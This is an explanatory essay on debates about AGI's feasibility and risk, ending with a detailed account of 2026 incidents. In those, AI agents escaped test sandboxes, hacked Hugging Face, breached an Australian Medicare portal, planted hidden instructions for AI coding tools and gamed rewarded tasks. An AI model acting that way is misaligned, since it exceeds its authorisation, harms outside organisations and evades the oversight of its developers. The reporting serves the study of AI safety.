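Results that OpenAI published alongside the paper show how much abstaining can matter. On a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, its model o4-mini abstained 1 per cent of the time, answered 24 per cent of questions correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained 52 per cent of the time, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. A test that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. These models date from 2025, and OpenAI chose questions that were difficult for earlier models, so the figures illustrate the trade-off, not current error rates in ordinary use.

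Models can also make errors when they have all the facts they need. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counted them correctly by spelling the word out letter by letter. A search engine helps a model find a birthday but doesn't prevent this sort of error, and a model rewarded for guessing will still guess when its search finds nothing.

### Learning to behave like a person

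In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove a much more ambitious theorem, that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. This means that the time it takes grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

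They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program A, no longer than some given length, that satisfies

P(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The term ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as the situations become more complex, but no faster than the inverse of a polynomial. Dr Ingenia's program therefore only has to do slightly better than chance, and she doesn't have to find such a program every time.

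The proof depends on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies data and promises that either a short program can predict every answer, or no program of that length can do noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which is true is intractable. But if Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could apply it to the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect one would have to exist. She could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so her learning method cannot exist.

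Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that fails to meet even this low standard.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the argument. Dr Ingenia's data are supposed to describe human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on any data that a computer could efficiently generate. Such data include the outputs of codes designed to look random. Human behaviour is far more orderly. For example, a record of people's chess moves reflects the rules of chess. A method could learn from data on human behaviour but fail on the codes, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

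Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no network can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, which networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell light pictures from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data and an easy target, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works on arbitrary data. Their result therefore isn't a minimum for the real difficulty, although they present it as one.

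One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including a code. Guerzhoy doubts they can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the data could include their written working, which might make the algorithm much easier to learn. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

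Existing models also seem to pass Dr Ingenia's test, at least for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random guess at the next token of human-written text is right once in 100,000 attempts. Chinchilla's error of about 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of 14 per cent for the actual next token. This success may not extend to more complex situations, as van Rooij and colleagues could reply, but the theorem doesn't prove that for human data.

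### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The fourth limit is real, but written reasoning largely removes it. If a ball is under one of five cups, a person given a list of swaps can follow them one at a time to find it. A transformer that has to answer immediately must work out the effect of the whole list in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of fixed depth in which the number of components grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length and some components can take majority votes. According to a standard conjecture, following the cups is not in TC⁰. If the conjecture is true, every such transformer must fail on some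 sufficiently long lists, whatever its weights.

The solution is to let the model write down where the ball is after each swap. Each pass then has to deal with only one swap, and the text serves as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with t written tokens can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. What it can do depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

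| Written tokens | Approximate number when n = 1,000 | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to n | 1,000 | Following the cups, and any other process with a fixed number of states |
| In proportion to n² | 1,000,000 | Finding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Varies | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

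These results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that gradient descent will find them. The proofs also use a slightly modified transformer whose numerical precision increases with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues that needs only finite precision. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, while transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

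This fits the large gap between what models can do with and without written reasoning. But writing a million tokens takes time and money, and each token is another chance for error. LeCun's argument therefore applies most directly to written reasoning, the method that overcomes the one-pass limit, so checking and repairing errors is even more important there.

### Imperfect does not mean worse than people

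People make errors in long tasks, state falsehoods with confidence, and need paper to multiply large numbers. If human thinking is a form of computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume for their proof, then the diagonal argument also applies to people. For any professor, there is a possible world in which she is wrong about infinitely many things. This doesn't make her any less intelligent, and AGI only has to match human intelligence.

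A proof that networks can't match people would need a premise that is true of networks and false of people. Roger Penrose proposed one in 1989, based on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their minds can't be following a set of rules. But they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that people can always tell whether a set of rules is consistent.

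In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because intelligence arises in complex systems that no model can capture. People also act in non-ergodic environments, which roughly means that even a very long record of the past may not be representative of the future. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this makes exact prediction hopeless. But a machine can match a person's abilities without being an exact model of that person. Two doctors can be equally good at diagnosis even though neither can predict what the other will say. People also face a future that may not resemble the past, and they manage by using rough models and correcting them often.

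Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss the evidence from rising test scores, citing leaked questions, badly designed tests and developers who train for the test. These are good reasons to distrust some scores, but they don't explain how AI could help prove theorems that nobody had proved before.

An occasional false statement may be tolerable in a first draft but not in a prescription. To decide whether a system is good enough for a particular job, users need to know how often it is wrong, how serious its errors are and whether anyone will catch them in time. They can't learn any of this from a proof that the error rate can never be exactly zero.

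## Whether catastrophe requires general intelligence

Even if Sublime is right that AGI is unlikely soon, his conclusion about risk needs two unstated premises:

- Only an AGI could cause a catastrophe through its capabilities.
- People can set aside a danger that is unlikely to arrive soon.

If the first is false, systems well short of AGI could cause society-wide harm, and Sublime's list of present harms gives a poor idea of what is at stake. If the second is false, it may be worth preparing for AGI even if his forecast is correct.

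Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that when narrow systems go wrong, the consequences are "limited in scope", even if dire, and that because general intelligence seems remote, there is "still plenty of time" to make it safe.

### Dangerous systems that are not general

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), Marcus rejected the first premise but agreed with Sublime about LLMs, which he called an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. He was worried about mediocre AI, his term for unreliable systems that many people use and that have access to other software. He argued that power matters more than intelligence and is often a matter of access, since a single fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He also feared that terrorists might use LLMs to produce propaganda that led to nuclear war, or to help spread a pathogen, though he admitted that nobody knows how likely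 this is. The nuclear codes example is the better argument because it shows that access can make up for a lack of intelligence and doesn't depend on a forecast about terrorists.

A system with a single skill could also affect much of society. A hypothetical program might be superhuman at breaking into computers and poor at everything else. It couldn't summarise a newspaper article or plan a meal, and it would score close to zero on most of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure. But if it could find unknown flaws in almost any software within minutes, and somebody told it to take over as many machines as it could, it could reach power companies, hospitals and banks, because they all run on computers. The Brookings argument does not account for this difference between how many things a system can do and how many things it can affect.

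Much cruder programs have already caused damage in this way. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. It followed fixed instructions and exploited known weaknesses.

Defenders could still resist the imaginary program by disconnecting machines, restoring backups and using a copy of it to find flaws first. The program couldn't talk an engineer into leaving a connection open or guess what a government would do next. It might cause a blackout that killed thousands of people, but keeping control of a country against people trying to take it back would probably require something like the breadth of an AGI. The first premise is therefore plausible for a permanent takeover by AI, but false for catastrophes in general.

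Some neural networks design proteins and can do little else, yet they have dangerous uses. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that design tools could rework known harmful proteins so that some screening programs missed many of the new versions. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. After developers updated the screening software, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The update shows that defenders can respond, and turning a sequence into a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Even so, the design tools weakened a safeguard against catastrophe without having general intelligence.

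Errors could also add up to a catastrophe without an attacker. Evan Zimmerman, an investor writing in VentureBeat, imagines nuclear power stations whose software shares a hidden fault. After twenty years of flawless operation, several fail in the same year, by which time everyone who could run them by hand has retired or died. The story is fictional, but using the same few systems everywhere does create this weakness.

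The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophe. In the decisive kind, AI overtly takes over, for example through an uncontrollable superintelligence. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms such as security weaknesses and the erosion of economic and political institutions build up until a society can no longer cope. For example, a country might normally recover from 99 out of 100 major cyberattacks. If years of fraud and distrust reduce this to 90, each attack is ten times as likely to cause a collapse, even though no single AI system did anything dramatic.

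Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, discuss this distinction in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also worry more about the accumulative kind, but expect it to come more from companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests than from attackers. They think such harms are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

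AGI could still be dangerous. A general system with the same skill at intrusion could also persuade engineers, earn money and anticipate its opponents, so it would lack the weaknesses that held back the imaginary program. Marcus calls LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for later technology that may be harder to control. He also objects to ignoring one danger because another is greater. He points out that car accidents kill fewer people than cancer, but nobody concludes that we should repeal seat-belt laws.

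### What "unlikely soon" allows

A forecaster can give 2050 as the median date for AGI and still see a 10 per cent chance of it within a decade. Suppose this is the right figure, that the risk is the same every year, and that preparing for AGI takes six years. If work starts today, the chance that AGI arrives before the work is finished is

1 − 0.9^(6/10) ≈ 6.1%

The preparations would be ready in time for the other 3.9 percentage points. If work starts in four years, it finishes at the end of the decade, too late for all 10 points. Suppose also that AGI would cost an unprepared world $10 trillion, and that preparation would halve the loss. Starting now instead of in four years is then worth 3.9 per cent of $5 trillion, or just under $200 billion, even if we ignore everything after the first decade.

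Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no similar past events and no precise model, so the probabilities are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. If the chance of AGI is 1 per cent instead of 10, the benefit of starting now falls to about $20 billion, and at 0.01 per cent it is $200 million.

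They add that precaution can also do harm. If governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful models, more products would depend on each model, and one flaw could affect them all. Defenders might also lose tools they need to find weaknesses in their own systems. The calculation above leaves out these harms.

The strongest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), whose contributors include several people behind the AI 2027 scenario. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if it didn't exist. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a better-founded risk than AI catastrophe, but forecasters also disagree about how likely nuclear war is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups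 of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project also points out that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a global pandemic because it depended on assumptions not yet proved.

The $200 billion figure is useless as a budget, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, but the point about timing doesn't depend on it. If the work takes six years and people start only when the danger is two years away, they will finish too late. This is a good reason to begin with preparations that are cheap or useful in any case, such as securing hospital computers, and a much weaker reason to impose restrictions that would do harm if AGI never came.

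Reassurances that there is still time can also go out of date quickly. In July 2025 Brookings said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. A year later Kirgis and colleagues reported agents that did all the engineering for two research projects, although the original authors rejected the results.

### AI as normal technology

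Narayanan and Kapoor reach a conclusion much like Sublime's without his premise about architecture. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet, which can transform a society but only over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on a distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. The usual fear is that growing capability gives AI systems power, and that people then lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making sure a system does what its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep capable systems from gaining power by limiting what they can access.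 A company could let an agent prepare payments for this month's invoices without giving it the bank password. Software could block payments above a certain sum, and a person could review unusual ones and reverse mistakes.

Limits on access work only if the system cannot get around them. The intrusion program is therefore a hard case, because its one skill is getting access that nobody gave it. The agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 had some of the same skill.

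The essay's best-known argument is that new technology spreads slowly. Researchers invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around the production line. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

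Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes can cause serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the medical software company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the same caution to answer the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would be withdrawn long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI might instead behave well until it had enough power to act otherwise. They treat such deception as an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because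 further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth.

The essay leaves out military AI, which is a large omission because armed forces have the most dangerous equipment and often the strongest reasons to hurry.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week will suffer less from a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign government or an AI. The hospital can prepare this way without knowing when, or whether, AGI will arrive. Resilience is therefore a better answer to uncertainty than Sublime's forecast, which is useful only if it is correct.

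### Objections and common ground

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong users. Hospitals may be slow to buy software, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having adopted it. The figure doesn't show how often they used it or how much they relied on it. The AI Futures Project expects the most important users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately. If this quickly led to far more capable models, slow adoption by hospitals and factories would offer little protection.

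The AI Futures Project also doubts that limits on access can hold for long. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service, which is why spy agencies check their staff's loyalty as well as secure their computers. Similarly, the project thinks controls will work on AI systems close to human ability but fail on much more capable ones. The comparison is persuasive if such systems are coming, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI themselves.

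Narayanan and Kapoor made this doubt testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replied that there is no reason the best human performance so far should be the limit, since human forecasting has itself improved greatly since the 1980s. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that people improve because they get better tools, including AI. This makes the prediction harder to refute, because people can use any AI that beats them. A fair test would have to specify in advance which tools people may use.

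In the same newsletter post, they separate their economic argument from their safety argument, so that a reader can accept one and reject the other. They also warn against treating a disappointing new model as support for their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly.

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people. All five agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Narayanan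 and Kapoor thought it would take much longer, because a system would have to learn from the real world as well as in a laboratory.

They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. Both sides recommended these precautions without first settling their disagreement about when AGI might arrive.

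They agreed that AI might outscore the best people even on ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, and models were at or near full marks by November 2026. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 already make this doubtful, if mathematics counts as science.

The joint statement also said that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined in *AI as Normal Technology* Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They criticised the claim, noting that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. But they still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work almost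 autonomously on some tasks for very long periods. If so, either strong AGI is closer than they think or a system can be highly autonomous without it. The second possibility is another reason to doubt that only AGI could be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the main update to their position on risk the same month, in reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026). Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its dangers in cybersecurity and biology might justify extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, conceded that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before they can do harm. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers,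 and on how quickly societies become resilient.

They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and they describe American governments' efforts at resilience so far as underwhelming. They still prefer resilience to restricting models, because freely available models were only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would give defenders little extra time. But resilience protects people only once somebody has built it, and such preparations take years.

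### Who holds which views

LeCun and Marcus agree that LLMs are not the way to AGI but disagree about the danger. LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea that AI threatens humanity was nonsense. Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told the US Senate in July 2023 that human-level AI could be years or decades away. He is especially worried about systems that adopt their own survival as a goal. By October 2025 he and Hinton had signed a statement supporting restrictions on developing superintelligence, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. In January 2026 Huang complained on the podcast No Priors that predictions of doom were doing damage.

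A person's opinion of neural networks is thus a poor guide to how much danger they see:

| | Route to AGI | Danger | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | LLMs will not get there alone; hybrids are more promising | Unreliable AI with too much access now, and AI that is harder to control later | Marcus, March 2023; Belle and Marcus, 2026 |
| LeCun | LLMs will not reach human level, but other networks might | Rejects the idea that AI threatens humanity | Brown University, April 2026; Wall Street Journal, October 2024 |
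| Hinton | General-purpose AI may arrive within 20 years | Loss of control, possibly extinction | CBS, March 2023; superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
| Bengio | Human-level AI may be years or decades away | Systems that form dangerous goals of their own, such as survival | Senate testimony, July 2023; Brookings, July 2025 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Strong AGI will not come from scaling LLMs in a laboratory | Misuse, accidents and social harms; catastrophic misalignment is speculative | Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025; Asterisk, November 2025 |
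| Huang | AGI has arrived | Considers predictions of doom harmful | Revell, September 2026; No Priors, January 2026 |

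## AI agents that acted without authorisation

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers without authorisation, meaning that neither the agents' developers nor their users had permitted it. The four best-documented cases all happened while a company or a government institute was training or testing models without the safeguards of released products. None involved a customer, so they don't show how often released products misbehave.

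### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but all the agents could use the same internal service to install software.

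Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found afterwards that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. From 8 July they left each other messages on the shared service, and they used previously unknown flaws in the service to get onto the internet. There they found login details that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, had accidentally made public.

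Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to tests of this kind.

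In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what the agents were trying to achieve. The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others.

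Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't just submit it, because they assumed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Hundreds of agents spent days on this problem, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues had better evidence, because they could read the agents' written reasoning. Agents acknowledged in it that the attack was unethical and outside the assigned task, but joined in anyway to help the others. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 per cent took part.

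The sandbox failed, but OpenAI's staff had also missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May one team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests two days later.

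Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 20 July, while investigating a separate break-in by agents into its own systems, OpenAI connected the two incidents after finding login details that matched those stolen from Hugging Face.

OpenAI chose which dates the outside researchers could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report. The researchers relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, so their counts are approximate. But OpenAI and Hugging Face have both confirmed the main events.

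### Tests with internet access

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and four of the runs affected the same one, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*.

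The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which players practise hacking by finding hidden data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies them as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, so the models did not have to escape from it. The incidents began in April, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) describes as further unauthorised access to other people's systems.

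The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, provided internet access deliberately. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that the institute also switched off the developers' cyber safety filters for its test. Between 25 and 28 July, it gave seven models a hacking challenge and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Agents contacted real people with malicious files, planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI programming tools, and left behind accounts that later agents could use.

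The institute had left internet access open in this test, and no technical controls restricted the agents to their assigned targets, so no sandbox failed. Its staff found the activity themselves and contained it within about an hour. The institute's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, states that the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, did no harm.

It is also unclear how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. In a hacking exercise, the companies and employees are usually fictional. An agent that mistakes a real person for part of the exercise has misunderstood its situation, whereas many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had written that they were going beyond their task. Labelling test targets more clearly might prevent the mistake but would do little to stop agents that knowingly exceed their task.

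The rate of about 8 per cent (10 of 122 runs) comes from agents that had a hacking task, an internet connection and no filters, so it would be wrong to apply it to a chatbot asked to plan a holiday.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is closer to ordinary use because the task had nothing to do with hacking. During training, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health research agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

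OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The agent did read some internal files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server. The portal had a security flaw, and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the agent or alert the Australian government.

OpenAI discovered the breach in a later review of "billions" of training and test runs, and had documented it internally by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about a day and a half later. In the meantime, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister without mentioning the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia. *Culmea ironiei* also reports that the agent accessed three other systems.

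OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie* reports that, according to Kwon, staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to settle with the other side's technical staff. He said new monitoring had allowed OpenAI to report another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar break-ins at Australian government services and found none.

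Nobody outside the companies knows how many other cases there have been. California sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleges that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these incidents public. As IBTimes UK points out, the allegation doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

HCC's *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten* describes an alleged incident in which agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a site where programmers publish software, and its operators had to stop registering new users for a time. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports tens of thousands of security incidents under investigation at leading AI companies. The two figures are hard to compare because an "incident" could be anything from a blocked attempt to a successful break-in.

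### Isolation, training and skill

One explanation is that the companies did not isolate or monitor their models properly. Plenty of evidence supports this, including the shared service at OpenAI, the alarms its staff underestimated and the internet connection that Anthropic didn't know about. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

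In preliminary tests, OpenAI also found that agents attacked outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they used the harness and instructions from its released programming tool. This is encouraging for customers, but it is the company's own result, and many attacks could still occur over a large number of runs. If one run in 100 led to an attack without these safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 100 such runs in every million.

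Agents were able to get out because they were poorly isolated, and the best explanation for why they tried is their training. In reinforcement learning, the reward contains no information about how the model earned it. If cheating earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt at an impossible task earns 0, training makes cheating more likely.

OpenAI found real examples of agents acting without authorisation. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time there. Both agents were rewarded. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior". Genies in stories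 grant a wish, but not in the way the person wanted.

Cheating of this sort and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common over the training runs that led to the Hugging Face attack. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because training also made the model more skilled. A model that gets better at finding flaws will exploit more of them even if it is no more inclined to look for them. To separate skill from inclination, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with every rewarded cheat removed from its training, and compare how they behave. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training. METR wants future investigators to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training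 runs, according to The Decoder.

The remaining explanation is the agents' skill. They found previously unknown flaws in professional software and combined them. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to controlling machines across several clusters of servers. A much weaker model with the same faulty training might never have left the sandbox.

In the AI Security Institute's test, five of the seven models took no unauthorised actions, although all seven had internet access. Those five may have lacked the ability or the tendency to do so. OpenAI's two models are a more useful comparison. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. Training therefore probably accounts for much of the difference in their behaviour,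 though nobody has published a controlled comparison.

These explanations are compatible because a break-in requires an attempt, enough skill and a gap in the defences:

P(break-in) = P(attempt) × P(skill, given an attempt) × P(gap, given both)

If each probability is 10 per cent, break-ins will average one per 1,000 runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so even at this rate it could have expected dozens of break-ins. Reducing any one of the probabilities to zero would prevent all of them. But a more skilled agent finds gaps that a weaker one would miss, so a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold the next one. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

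### Pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted cyber tests by outside partners and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

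OpenAI now uses other models to read its agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or escape. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI is also expanding training that penalises misbehaviour. A penalty works only if the developer catches enough of the cheating. Suppose that a successful cheat earns one point and a detected one loses four. An agent that cheats on an impossible task still gains points on average if the chance of detection is below 20 per cent.

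On 20 September, soon after the new monitoring began, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

Later that week OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents' probing of American government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

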